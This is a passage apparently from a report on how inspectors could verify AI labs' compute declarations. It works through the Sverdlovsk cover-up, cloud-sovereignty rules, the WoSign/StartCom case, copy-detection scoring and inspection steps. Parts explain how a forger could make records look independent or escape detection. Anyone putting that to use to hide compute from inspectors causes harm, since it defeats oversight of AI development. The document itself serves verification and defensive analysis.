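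Several Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, had good reasons to find the account plausible. Anthrax was a known problem among livestock in the region, and animals had died that spring. New cases had also appeared for about six weeks. Many experts expected inhaled anthrax to make people ill within days, so the timing seemed to fit a supply of bad meat better than a single cloud of spores.

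The visitors could also point to real damage in the victims' intestines. *Pathology of Inhalational Anthrax in 42 Cases from the Sverdlovsk Outbreak of 1979* (Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues, 1993) later reported intestinal lesions in 39 of the 42 bodies, caused by infection that had spread through the blood. The Soviet account left out the chest bleeding typical of inhaled anthrax, which all 42 had.

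The official death toll was also nearly right, but the official cause was a lie. A lab could similarly report the right number of accelerator-hours but describe forbidden research as customer service. US intelligence agencies suspected an accident from the start but could not convince the doubters.

In May 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak, and a team that included Meselson visited the city the following month. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. They traced where the patients had been during the day in early April and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone about four kilometres long, running south from the military facility to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages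 along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

The zone matched the wind on Monday 2 April 1979. The estimated weight of the spores released was between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. The last victims fell ill about six weeks later, so the long series of cases was consistent with a single release after all.

The Soviet authorities had overlooked several sources. Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, the pathologists who did the autopsies, had hidden their notes and tissue samples. Families remembered where their relatives had worked. Grave markers showed names and dates of death, and the city's airport had recorded the wind for ordinary weather reports. Nobody had altered the wind readings, presumably because nobody saw their relevance to an outbreak officially blamed on tainted meat.

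Sverdlovsk therefore strongly supports the claim that a state can coordinate false records well enough to mislead capable foreign experts for years. It also shows that a state can miss records whose importance it does not foresee. But most of the overlooked sources were inside the Soviet Union, where foreigners could not use them until the government allowed it. Finding the correct answer took 13 years, whereas an inspectorate might have to rule on a monthly declaration within weeks.

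### The work of matching a false record

Forging an AI lab's records would raise different problems. In the invented case, the hidden accelerators used about 2 gigawatt-hours in a month. If a government told the utility to remove this from the building's meter readings, they would no longer match the utility's separate measurements of the power delivered by the local line. If that line carried 10 gigawatt-hours that month, a fifth of it would be unaccounted for, and an engineer looking for theft or a broken meter might notice.

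The gap would be easy to miss in the utility's overall figures. If a company supplies 1,000 gigawatt-hours a month and loses 5 percent of it in its wires, its losses would rise from 50 to 52 gigawatt-hours. Whether the forgery shows therefore depends on how detailed the records are. Unlike a dishonest lab, the state can also order changes to the line readings.

The host state can also keep the inspectors out, by declaring a building a military site or citing state secrets when they ask for its meter readings. This is much easier than coordinating four organisations' records. But it warns the inspectors that something may be wrong, whereas a successful forgery gives them false reassurance.

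### Would somebody talk?

One objection is that a forgery across several organisations needs many participants, and one of them will probably talk. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate how likely that is, using three secrets that eventually came out: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated; and flawed forensic work at the FBI. His lowest estimate was that each participant has about a four-in-a-million chance per year of exposing the secret.

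This rate supports the objection only for huge conspiracies. If the forgery in the invented case needed 40 people across the lab, the provider, the utility and a ministry, the chance that any of them would expose it within a year would be about 0.016 percent.

Grimes's rate is probably too low because, for PRISM, he counted the NSA's whole workforce of about 30,000, although far fewer people knew about the programme. If only one in a hundred knew, the rate for that case would be a hundred times higher, but a secret shared by 40 people would still have less than a 2 percent chance of exposure in a year. For that chance to reach 50 percent, the rate would have to be about 1.7 percent per person per year. That might be realistic for engineers who find the project frightening and have a safe way to report it, but it is less likely for security-cleared staff whom a ministry has picked for their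 loyalty.

The Soviet germ-weapons programme is a warning against relying only on the number of people involved to expose a secret. It employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments got their first detailed account from a senior insider only in 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected, about 15 years after the programme's main organisation began work. Software agents could make such secrets easier to keep by reducing the number of accomplices a forger needs.

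Leaks are still the best reason to doubt that a state can hide anything, and an agreement could make them more likely by protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. But a leak can inform a particular decision only if it comes in time. Inspectors should not treat the silence of 40 people over a month as evidence that they have nothing to tell.

### What domestic agreement can still show

The critic's conclusion holds for a violation that the state successfully helps to hide. If the state can make every record match, agreement is equally likely whether the declaration is true or the state is helping to hide a violation, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is 1.

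Many violations would not have the state's help. A lab might hide a project from its own government as well as from foreigners, for example because the government supports the agreement and would punish the lab. Domestic records are good evidence against this kind of lie. Suppose inspectors start with an 80 percent chance that the declaration is true, a 10 percent chance that the lab is lying alone and a 10 percent chance that the state is helping it lie. Five domestic sources agree with the declaration, and a lab acting alone would get a lie past each one 10 percent of the time.

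| Possibility | Before the comparison | After five domestic sources agree |
|---|---|---|
| The declaration is true | 80% | 88.9% |
| The lab is lying alone | 10% | About 0.0001% |
| The lab is lying with the state's help | 10% | 11.1% |

The comparison has practically ruled out a lie by the lab alone, which slightly raises the chance of a lie with the state's help. If a state-backed forgery has a 30 percent chance of failing visibly before the inspectors decide, through a leak or a mismatch, the chance of a state-backed lie falls to about 8 percent. That is still about 70,000 times the chance that the lab acted alone.

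Domestic cross-checks are most valuable when inspectors have other reasons to think the host state wants the agreement to work. The state's reasons to cheat matter more here than its laws. A government that pays for the lab's research, or fears it is losing a race, warrants more initial suspicion than one with little to gain from cheating.

### How governments define a provider free from foreign control

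European governments have already tried to decide when a cloud provider is safe from pressure by a state, because Europe relies heavily on foreign providers. According to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's proposed regulation, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three non-EU companies hold more than 70 percent of the European cloud market. In a joint statement on cloud sovereignty in November 2025, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI (2025) and the BSI, described reliance on non-European technology as a significant liability for national security.

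France has the oldest detailed test of the three below. ANSSI's 2022 version of the SecNumCloud label requires a provider to have its headquarters in the EU. No single non-EU company may hold more than 24 percent of the provider's capital or votes, and non-EU companies together may hold no more than 39 percent. They also may not have a veto or appoint most of the board. The rules still allow foreign technology. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales operates with Google, gained the label in December 2025.

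Germany's BSI published its own catalogue, the Criteria Enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy (C3A), on 27 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Criteria enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy (C3A)*. The criteria are not binding, but the government can write them into laws and tenders. To meet them, a provider must be under the effective control of European or German companies and give 90 days' notice of ownership changes that could affect its status, according to the hosting company ScaleUp Technologies.

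C3A's requirements go beyond ownership. According to heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*, a provider must be able to keep operating when cut off from a non-European cloud company, and must test this at least once a year. Everyone with physical or logical access to the provider's systems must be an EU citizen living in the EU or, under a stricter option, in Germany.

CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, objects that the BSI's C3A framework requires the main provider to be under European control but requires its subcontractors only to have a registered main branch in the EU or Germany. An American company could then run the underlying machines through a local subsidiary. According to heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*, CISPE also complains that C3A requires a yearly analysis of the risk of foreign access but no action to reduce it. It adds that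 smaller European firms could not meet some technical demands, such as keeping a daily copy of the source code they use. Luise Kranich of the BSI replied that complete self-sufficiency is neither possible nor desirable, and that the aim is to make dependence controllable.

CISPE's complaint about metadata matters most to an inspector, who would consult usage logs and billing accounts. CISPE argues that the analysis of foreign access covers only information that customers generate and leaves out metadata, telemetry and account information. Other parts of C3A do cover more, and arc42's *C3A* describes separate rules on where a provider stores account data and derived data. But the debate is mostly about who can read the logs and accounts, not who can change them.

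### The EU's four assurance levels

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. It would rate cloud services at four levels, which differ most in how they treat foreign control. All four require the provider to be established in the EU and to keep its equipment there.

| Level | Is control from outside the EU allowed? | Who assesses the service? |
|---|---|---|
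| 1 | Yes, unless the foreign state makes the provider report software flaws to it before anyone is known to have exploited them | The provider itself |
| 2 | Yes, if safeguards stop the foreign owner or state from reaching customer data, disrupting the service or imposing foreign sanctions | An outside auditor |
| 3 | No, except from countries that the Commission has formally recognised | An outside auditor |
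| 4 | No, and no foreign party may have effective control over the software either | An outside auditor |

Public bodies would normally have to buy at least level 1. Those that help preserve public order, in fields such as defence and policing, would need level 2, 3 or 4, depending on a risk assessment.

Some critics find the proposal too harsh and others too weak. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, a statement for the technology trade association CCIA Europe, Peters (2026) objects that it would exclude trusted foreign companies because of where they are headquartered, and claims that no major technology-producing nation, including the EU, meets the proposal's standard for recognised countries. CCIA wants to replace rules about origin with technical security tests. Those tests might suit a buyer worried about hackers, but they would not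 help an inspector much, because a technically secure provider can still obey its government.

*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) argues that the act would probably preserve the status quo. Level 2 leaves room for American cloud companies, level 3 has an exception for recognised countries, and the assessment ignores hardware. About 70 percent of public-sector activities would stay at level 1.

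The act is not yet law. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* page lists it under the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Parliament and the Council of national governments have equal say. According to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), the Parliament presented a report on the act on 11 November. A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still classed it as legislation in progress.

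### Turning the test round

All these rules protect a government and its citizens from *foreign* states. An inspector who suspects the host state is concerned about that state's influence over the provider, so features that earn a provider a high rating can make it a less reliable source.

| Feature | Why a government buyer wants it | What it means for inspecting a lab in the same country |
|---|---|---|
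| Staff are citizens and residents | Foreign states find it harder to pressure them | The host state can pressure all of them |
| All data, including telemetry, stays in the territory | Foreign courts find it harder to reach | No copy exists elsewhere to compare |
| The service can run without its foreign partner | A foreign government cannot switch it off | The partner may no longer see the records |
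| In a state of defence, the provider can hand operations to federal authorities (C3A) | The state can keep vital services running | The state can take over the system that holds the records |

The EU's version is somewhat less restrictive than Germany's stricter option, because it allows staff and data to be in any of the 27 member states. A provider in Sweden that holds records about a lab in France answers to a different government than the lab does, although EU states cooperate closely and might share an interest in hiding the project.

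For the same reason, a provider can fail the European test and still be useful to inspectors. If a French lab rented machines from Microsoft, the American control that worried the senators would mean France was not the only state with power over the provider. For a lab in the United States, Microsoft would be a domestic record keeper. Foreign ownership alone is not enough, whichever country hosts the lab, because the local subsidiary has to obey local law and its staff can face local prosecution. It helps mainly if the parent company keeps its own records abroad.

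Inspectors could reuse much of the evidence that the Commission's proposal asks auditors to collect. The auditors would trace every holding of at least 5 percent of the capital or votes up to its ultimate owners, and examine vetoes and rights to appoint managers. They would also look for long-term contracts and loans that give someone control equivalent to an owner's. An inspector would look for the host state in the same documents, perhaps as a shareholder, as a lender, or through a defence ministry that buys most of the provider's services.

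The proposal also requires a foreign-controlled provider to prove that it cannot comply "legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request to access data or disrupt the service, and to keep a log of such requests. An inspector would instead need to know whether the provider could alter its records on request, since access alone does not make them false. A log of the host state's requests would be of little use, because the host could order the provider to leave one out.

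A German provider can show that it has no legal duty to obey the US government, but it cannot show this for the German government, so legal evidence could not establish its independence from its own host state. The inspector can only ask whether anyone within the host state's reach is technically able to change the record. If the provider's billing staff in the host state can read the usage data but only engineers in another country can edit it, an order to the local staff would not be enough to change the record.

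## Finding hidden links from outside

A company hiding a link to another company will not help inspectors find it, and a secret order may force an honest company to keep quiet. Investigators in other fields have often had to work without cooperation, and have found hidden links in company registers, technical traces that firms leave in their products, and mistakes that two sets of data share.

### Two certificate authorities

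When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a digital certificate to confirm the site is genuine. The site gets the certificate from a certificate authority, a company that verifies who controls a web address. Browser makers decide which authorities to trust, and their browsers reject certificates from any others. A trusted authority can issue a certificate for almost any site, so one careless or dishonest authority can put users of almost any site at risk.

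In August 2016 the code-hosting site GitHub told Google that WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's addresses without permission, according to *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016). Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, investigated in public with outside researchers. They found other violations and learned that WoSign had bought StartCom, an Israeli certificate authority, in November 2015 without telling them. If the purchase had stayed hidden, WoSign could have kept issuing certificates under StartCom's name after browser makers stopped trusting WoSign.

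### A sale that both companies denied

In *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom*, Gervase Markham (2016), who worked on Mozilla's certificate programme, traced WoSign's purchase of StartCom through company registers in three places. A company called StartCom CA Ltd appeared in Hong Kong on 5 August 2015, and another with the same name appeared in Britain 16 days later. The British register listed "StartCom CA Ltd" as the owner of the British company, which looked circular, but Markham concluded that it meant the Hong Kong company, which WoSign wholly owned. Around 1 November, the 15 shareholders of the original Israeli company transferred all their shares to the British one. WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, became its sole director.

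The sale was legal and the documents were public, some of them for a small fee. But Mozilla required certificate authorities to report any change of control, and neither company reported the sale. When Mozilla asked in February 2016, Wang wrote that there was "no 'Change in legal ownership' in StartCom". StartCom's usual representative, Eddy Nigg, described a growing business relationship with WoSign. Wang was still calling the companies independent on 2 September. StartCom threatened legal action against a former employee who tried to publicise the sale.

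Markham published his findings on 9 September, and Wang replied that the transaction was not finished. Ten days later a WoSign press release called it an "equity investment". According to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, a Hebrew-speaking lawyer checked the Israeli documents for Mozilla and confirmed that WoSign had owned all of StartCom since 1 November 2015.

The two companies had also been voting separately in the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets rules for certificates, although companies with the same owner are supposed to share one vote. Both voted on seven ballots after the sale, though their votes never decided the result. The forum was counting one owner's opinion twice, as an inspector would by treating two linked records as separate evidence.

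### Traces in the certificates

The registers proved that WoSign could give StartCom orders, but WoSign insisted that the two companies ran separate systems. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom*, an investigation document from late September 2016, tested that claim using certificates collected in public archives. StartCom had closed its website for an upgrade on 18 December 2015 and reopened it four days later, and its certificates looked different afterwards.

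| Feature | StartCom before the closure | StartCom after the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | 56 bits long, beginning with a counter | 128 bits long, with the same odd pattern as WoSign's |
| Names of the certificates used for daily signing | Contained the word "Intermediate" | Followed WoSign's naming style |
| Quiet days | Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend | Saturday and Sunday, the weekend in China |

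The odd pattern was that WoSign's recent serial numbers, written in base 16, always began with a digit from 1 to 6. Mozilla asked how WoSign generated them, but the program WoSign supplied did not produce the pattern. Nobody found the cause, which made the pattern more useful, because another company was unlikely to have it by accident. If StartCom's own software had chosen the first digit evenly from 1 to 7, for example, the chance that none of a hundred serial numbers began with 7 would be (6/7)¹⁰⁰, or about one in five million.

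A shared vendor or a copied program could also explain such a pattern. Two other discoveries were harder to explain in these ways. While its website was closed, StartCom issued three certificates in the new format for Richard Wang's personal blog, with WoSign named as the organisation. In July 2016, a researcher changed one value in a request to StartCom's automated service and received certificates signed by WoSign. StartCom's service could therefore run WoSign's signing system, whatever the companies said about their independence.

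### The same false date

Those certificates also carried a false start date. The industry had banned new certificates that used SHA-1, an old and insecure signing method, from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by checking the start date, but the authority writes that date itself, so it could escape the ban by writing one from 2015.

Mozilla found 62 WoSign certificates dated Sunday 20 December 2015. Almost all the other certificates of this type were issued during office hours on Chinese working days, with a visible dip at lunch, so staff apparently issued them by hand. The 62 were spread over the whole 24 hours. Mozilla thought that somebody had backdated them without changing the time of day.

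Six of the 62 certificates contained proof of backdating. Their timestamps from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, were 10 to 28 days later than the start dates WoSign had written. WoSign could choose any start date, but it could not alter a timestamp from someone else's log. It had issued 898 certificates with such timestamps, and none of the others had a gap of more than 51 hours.

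The same date then appeared on a StartCom certificate. Tyro, an Australian payments company, had a SHA-1 certificate that expired on 7 June 2016. The next day a public log recorded a new one from StartCom, dated 20 December 2015, a day when StartCom's website was closed. If the date was real, Tyro, which normally bought its certificates elsewhere, had ordered this one six months early and left it unused. Mozilla found it more plausible that Tyro had needed a SHA-1 certificate in a hurry and that StartCom had used WoSign's method to backdate one.

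Mozilla concluded that WoSign and StartCom shared enough ownership, infrastructure and control for a penalty against either to apply to both. In October it announced that Firefox would reject new certificates from both companies, and that it would no longer accept audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed many of WoSign's failures. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) reports that both companies kept denying the backdating and the purchase until the data proved them. In September WoSign had defended most of the suspect certificates as normal orders, but by November, the PKI Consortium (2016) reported, it had admitted to backdating 64.

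The registers showed that WoSign had the power to direct StartCom from 1 November, but StartCom's certificates did not change until 18 December. An investigator who studied only the certificates would have found no sign of WoSign's latent control during those seven weeks. The registers alone would have revealed the power, but not that it was being used to break the rules. Outside reports had also already led Mozilla to look into the ownership.

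### Fides

Mozilla's team spent weeks on two companies. Ma, Mason and colleagues (2021) tried to find such links automatically across the whole industry in *What's in a Name?*. The name on a certificate is a poor guide to who controls it, because authorities are often sold and their certificates can last for decades. When browser makers stopped trusting the security company Symantec in 2017, Google's Chrome had to block 58 top-level certificates under eight organisations' names, seven of which gave no direct sign of Symantec.

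Their system, Fides, worked on 2.9 billion certificates from public logs and looked for three kinds of similarity.

The first was the structure of the certificates. Each authority's software includes certain fields in a certain order, and Fides recorded that arrangement as a fingerprint, ignoring contents such as the website's name. It then compared different issuers' sets of fingerprints. If one issuer had 10 fingerprints, another had 40, and they shared 6, the overlap was 6 divided by 10, the size of the smaller set, or 0.6. Fides counted an overlap of 0.5 or more as a link.

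Fides also compared the servers that browsers contact to check whether a certificate is still valid, leaving out companies that host many unrelated customers on the same equipment. Finally, it used 1,266 audit statements to identify which certificates auditors had covered together.

Fides treated two issuers as linked only if at least two of its three methods connected them. Another method confirmed 99 percent of the links found from fingerprints, but only 39 percent of those from servers and 12 percent of those from audits. After checking the results by hand, the researchers corrected the listed operator of 241 certificates in the industry's database and named an operator for 651 that were missing from it.

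The accuracy test used 28 past cases in which Mozilla's community had established who controlled certificates that nobody had properly declared. These cases involved 150 issuers. Fides grouped 48 of them, or 32 percent, all correctly. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 52 issuers and 31.8 percent.) Many of the issuers it missed had never issued a public certificate, so they had left no fingerprints. Among active issuers, it found 47 percent.

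### What a match and a silence are worth

Inspectors can use these figures to interpret a similar search. Suppose they initially put the probability that a lab and its cloud provider are linked at 5 percent. They run a search that finds 32 percent of real links and hardly ever reports a false one, and it finds nothing. The search would find nothing 68 percent of the time if there were a link, and close to 100 percent of the time if there were none. The probability of a link therefore falls only to 0.05 × 0.68 / (0.05 × 0.68 + 0.95), or about 3.5 percent. The ceiling on the likelihood ratio, which is one divided by the probability of a link, rises from 20 to 29. The true ceiling is probably lower, because many of the missing declarations in the test cases may have been oversights, and a company that hides a link on purpose should be harder to catch.

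A match is much stronger evidence, but inspectors still need to check it. In the 11 cases most like an inspection, the industry database listed separate owners and Fides found a link. In two of them, the database had spelled one company's name in two ways. Of the other nine, seven were real cases of shared or misreported operation and two were mistakes.

Both mistakes came from past ownership. Google bought two top-level certificates from an authority called GlobalSign in 2016, and Amazon made a similar purchase from GoDaddy. The certificates still resembled the sellers' because the sellers used to run them, and Fides did not account for dates. An inspector could make the same mistake with a cloud provider that a lab once owned and has since sold, so each piece of evidence for a link needs a date.

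The fingerprint method should transfer fairly well to a lab's records, because inspectors would already have the files. A usage export has its own column order, rounding, time zone and way of marking empty fields. If an invoice file that the provider supposedly produced has the same quirks as the lab's export, inspectors have a reason to ask where the provider got it. But the quirks could also come from billing software that the lab and the provider both bought.

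### Families of VPN apps

A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a user's internet traffic through the provider's servers, so the provider may be able to see all of it. In *Hidden Links*, Mixon-Baca, Knockel and Crandall (2025) asked whether popular VPN apps with different owners on paper were separate. They began with the 100 most downloaded apps, left out those with American providers, and picked 13 providers that looked related or deceptive. Ten of these fell into three families, whose apps had more than 700 million downloads. They found no links for the other three providers.

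| Family | Providers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Nearly identical code; one provider's password worked on another's servers |
| B | 5 | The same server addresses; a shared code file that named the other apps |
| C | 2 | The same secret key and the same oddly named code file, found nowhere else online |

The strongest evidence was in family A. The apps used Shadowsocks, a tool designed to get round Chinese internet censorship, and the developers had written its password into the apps. The researchers extracted a password and used it to connect to the servers of all three supposedly separate providers. A developer might copy a competitor's code, but that would not make the competitor's servers accept the developer's own password.

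Mixon-Baca and his co-authors ranked shared servers and passwords above similar code or similar privacy policies. Two providers could hire the same programmer without knowing it, and one could copy a rival's privacy policy. The researchers treated families A and B as separate because their code was different, although privacy policies in family B mentioned a company from family A. The providers' websites, business filings and app code were the most useful material for finding possible links. Domain registrations were little use because the owners had hidden their details, and social media was no help. Three of the 13 providers had no business filings in the database the researchers used.

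Their ranking agrees with the WoSign case, where the most damaging technical discovery was also a working connection, since StartCom's service issued WoSign's certificates on request. Fides is a partial exception, because fingerprints were its most precise method and server addresses were much weaker. A server address shows only where a machine is, and unrelated companies can rent space in the same place, but a password that opens both companies' machines is hard to explain unless somebody runs both.

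| Signal | What it can establish | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Company register | One owner has the power to give orders | An old filing that a later sale has overtaken |
| Same quirks in files or code | The same software produced both | A common vendor or a copied program |
| Same server addresses | The records pass through the same place | A hosting company with many customers |
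| One company's login works on the other's system | Somebody can act on both systems | Few, apart from a deliberate arrangement between the two |

The VPN companies set up separate legal entities but shared code, passwords and servers. The researchers could not say why, though they suggested that separate systems would have cost more to build and run. Inspectors may find the same carelessness in a commercial lab, but it is less likely in a state that needs to hide one building and has the money to do it properly. Published cases are also a biased sample, because they include only the hidden links that somebody found.

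### Shared mistakes

Even when the companies have left no other traces, the records may show that one came from the other. Computer scientists have studied this problem because websites often copy data from one another. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only source 1 is right about everyone. Source 4 copies source 3 exactly, and source 5 copies source 3 with one change. False entries are in italics.

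| Source | Suciu | Halevy | Balazinska | Dalvi | Dong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | UW | Google | UW | Yahoo! | AT&T |
| Source 2 | *MSR* | Google | UW | Yahoo! | *Google* |
| Source 3 | UW | *UW* | UW | *UW* | *UW* |
| Source 4 | UW | *UW* | UW | *UW* | *UW* |
| Source 5 | *UWisc* | *UW* | UW | *UW* | *UW* |

A majority vote among all five sources would get Halevy, Dalvi and Dong wrong, because source 3 is in effect counted three times. With only the first three sources, the vote would be right about four researchers and tied on Dong.

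Shared errors reveal the copying better than the number of matches does. Sources 3 and 5 agree on four researchers, and sources 1 and 2 agree on three. But three of the four answers that sources 3 and 5 share are false, while all those that sources 1 and 2 share are true. Two honest sources will often agree on the truth, because there is only one right answer, but they seldom make the same mistake by accident, because there are many wrong ones. Teachers use the same reasoning when two pupils give identical wrong answers in a multiple-choice test.

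Timing can also help reveal copying. A source that often reports a change before another source does is unlikely to be copying from it, while one that always reports changes later, even after a long delay, may be. If a source is much more or less accurate on the entries it shares with another source than on the rest, it probably copied the shared ones.

### A score for one shared mistake

Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling up Copy Detection*, worked out how much a single shared mistake should count as evidence of copying. In their example, ten sources name the capitals of five American states. Sources 2 and 3 are right only a fifth of the time, and both give Atlantic City instead of Trenton as the capital of New Jersey.

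Two independent sources give the same wrong city only if both are wrong (probability 0.8 × 0.8) and both choose the same wrong city out of an assumed 50, a chance of about 0.013. If one copied the entry from the other, only the original had to be wrong, and the chance is about 0.79, or 61 times as high. Li and colleagues also assume that a copier copies only 80 percent of its entries, which reduces the factor to about 49. The score is the natural logarithm of this factor, 3.89.

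The scores are logarithms, so those for different entries can be added. The two sources share three mistakes, which add 3.89, 3.86 and 3.83. They also share one true answer, which adds 1.6 because two such poor sources would seldom both be right. They disagree on Texas, which subtracts 1.6. The total is 11.58, so the data are more than 100,000 times as likely if one source copied the other as if the two were independent. This lowers the chance that they are independent from an initial 80 percent to 0.004 percent.

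Sources 0 and 1 also agree on four states, but all four answers are true and both sources are right 99 percent of the time. Their total score is 0.04, and the chance that they are independent stays at 79 percent. In real data from 876 online bookshops, the 2009 researchers found 471 pairs that were very likely to be dependent, which suggests a lot of copying.

Because the sources are the only evidence, the method starts with a guess at each source's accuracy, uses it to estimate which answers are true and which sources are copying, and repeats until the results settle. This can fail, as the example unintentionally shows. None of the ten sources names Tallahassee as the capital of Florida. Four say Orlando, and the method picks Orlando with 92 percent confidence. If every source contains the same lie, the method treats it as true and gives the sharing very little weight as evidence of copying.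 Inspectors therefore need some entries whose truth they can check in another way.

### Two compute logs with the same gap

Suppose a lab's scheduler log and its cloud provider's usage record both show no activity in one building from 3 a.m. to 6 a.m. The inspectors first have to find out whether the machines really stopped. If there was a power cut, both records are correct, and their agreement is only weak evidence of copying. If the electricity utility's readings show the building drawing full power all night, both records are wrong in the same way, which is stronger evidence.

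This calculation assumes that each record has one false gap in a 30-day month, and that separate faults are equally likely to begin in any of the month's 720 hours. Two unrelated gaps would begin in the same hour about once in 720 cases. If one record copies the other 80 percent of the time, a match is 0.2 + 0.8 × 720, or about 576, times as likely as it would be by chance. The score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 6.4. An initial 5 percent probability that the records are linked would rise to about 97 percent.

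The result depends heavily on how unusual the gap is. Many companies maintain their systems at a fixed time each week. If half of all false gaps begin in the same four maintenance hours of the month, two unrelated gaps will coincide about 6 percent of the time. That lowers the factor from 576 to about 13, and the suspicion rises only to about 40 percent. Gaps in both files that began at 3:17 on a Thursday morning, outside the maintenance hours, and lasted the same number of minutes would be stronger evidence of a shared controller.

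A high score can also have several explanations. The provider may have built its record from the lab's export. Somebody may have deleted the same hours from both records. Or one network failure may have stopped both systems from recording, which would mean the records share a weakness, but not necessarily a controller. Inspectors can distinguish some of these explanations by comparing earlier copies of the files. If the lab corrects its log on the 9th and the provider's record changes in the same way on the 10th, the provider is probably copying the lab's log, and the inspectors should count the two records as one source.

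### A forger who makes the mistakes differ

The main objection is that a careful forger would know all this. It could leave an hour out of one record, duplicate a job in the other and round the figures in each differently. The records would then look like the work of two imperfect companies. The test could make matters worse, because it treats differences as evidence of independence. The method described in *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) counts any entry that a copier has changed as the copier's own independent contribution.

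The objection is right about a forger with time, skill and access to every record, but it is weaker against an ordinary one. In the scoring above, a shared mistake adds about 3.9 and a difference subtracts 1.6, so it takes three differences to outweigh one mistake that the forger missed. The errors a forger adds also have to suit each system. The backdated certificates had varied times of day, but the times were wrong for an office that closed at night and stopped for lunch. To fake a convincing invoice, a forger has to know how that provider's billing normally goes wrong and invent faults that don't contradict records the forger cannot reach, such as the utility's readings.

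The forger also cannot vary the lie itself. In the invented case, every record must show that the 2,000 accelerators were idle. If a whistleblower later proves that they were running, the shared falsehood becomes evidence against all of those records. Inspectors would then have reason to recheck everything else those record keepers had confirmed, as Mozilla did when the false date appeared at a second company.

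Ordinary copying is easier to catch than forgery, because nobody adds false errors to a routine export. Old records are the best place to look for it, particularly those from before the agreement, when the lab had no reason to disguise where its provider's figures came from. If the provider billed from the lab's export then, inspectors should assume it still does until they learn otherwise.

But copying leaves no shared mistakes if the original is accurate, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out. The same problem arises with any lab that kept honest records until it had something to hide. Comparing records cannot reveal latent control either. Company registers may reveal control that comes from ownership, but without going inside, inspectors have little chance of finding control that comes from a password or a secret order.

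## Testing separateness during an inspection

Inspectors who can go inside a lab can look for shared passwords and copied files directly, instead of inferring them from company registers and odd file formats. The five steps below are adapted from auditing and control engineering, and nobody has yet used them together on an AI lab. Inspectors can use what they find in the early steps to decide where to aim the later ones.

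### Step 1: draw a dependency map

A *dependency map* is a diagram showing where each record's data comes from and who can change it along the way. Inspectors start at the instrument that first registers an event, such as a door reader, and trace the data through every program and file to the document they plan to rely on. At each step they note whose machine holds the data and what happens to it there.

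Inspectors should work from contracts, configuration files and interviews with the staff who run the exports. A diagram drawn by the lab's managers is only a starting point, because managers can be sincerely wrong about their own systems, as the Post Office was about Horizon.

Even an electricity reading is several steps removed from the power that accelerators draw. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models these steps. The electricity first passes through power supplies, distribution equipment and sometimes storage, which can smooth the power draw. The meter then averages the draw over a short window, applies a calibration factor and adds some noise. Whoever sets the calibration can lower every reading without editing a database, so the map should include the calibration.

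In the invented case of the lab with five sources and one false declaration, the inspectors' map looks like this.

| Record | Where the figure starts | What happens on the way | Who can change it on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Scheduler records | The scheduler notes when each job starts and stops | Database, then a nightly export | The lab |
| B. Cloud invoice | The same nightly export | The lab sends monthly totals, and the provider multiplies them by a price | The lab, then the provider |
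| C. Meter readings | The utility's meter at the building | The utility collects and stores half-hourly totals | The utility |
| D. Badge and rota records | Door readers and rota software | Databases on the lab's servers | The lab |
| E. Support data | The chip maker's log of activations and repairs | Storage on the maker's systems abroad | The chip maker |

The contract bases the provider's bills for the lab's dedicated cluster on the lab's own totals, so A and B come from the same source. The chip maker's file is separate, but the lab can stop its machines from contacting the maker, so a file with no entries is weaker evidence than one with entries.

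The map shows copying but can miss shared control. A and D never exchange data, so no line joins them, although one person may be able to edit both. The map also misses steps that nobody wrote down, such as a correction that a clerk types in by hand. The lab has to show inspectors its contracts and the layout of its computer systems, but it can black out prices and keep the documents on its own premises.

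### Step 2: find out who can really change each record

More people can usually change a database than are on its list of authorised users. An account's *effective permissions* are everything it can do, including what it could do after giving itself more access. To find every account that could change a record, inspectors first list those that can write to, delete from or restore it. They then add every account that can reset those accounts' passwords or change their rights, and repeat this step until no new accounts appear.

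The search should include outside contractors, emergency logins and the service accounts that software agents use. It should also cover the month under inspection, because people may have gained or lost access since then.

| Person | Listed access | What the person can do in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler administrator | Write to and delete from A | The same |
| Security office manager | Write to D | The same |
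| Door-system contractor | None | Write to D through a remote support login |
| Infrastructure engineer | None | Edit A and D, by resetting either administrator's password or restoring an altered backup |

Neither database lists the infrastructure engineer as a user, yet this engineer can change both. A, B and D therefore form one linked set.

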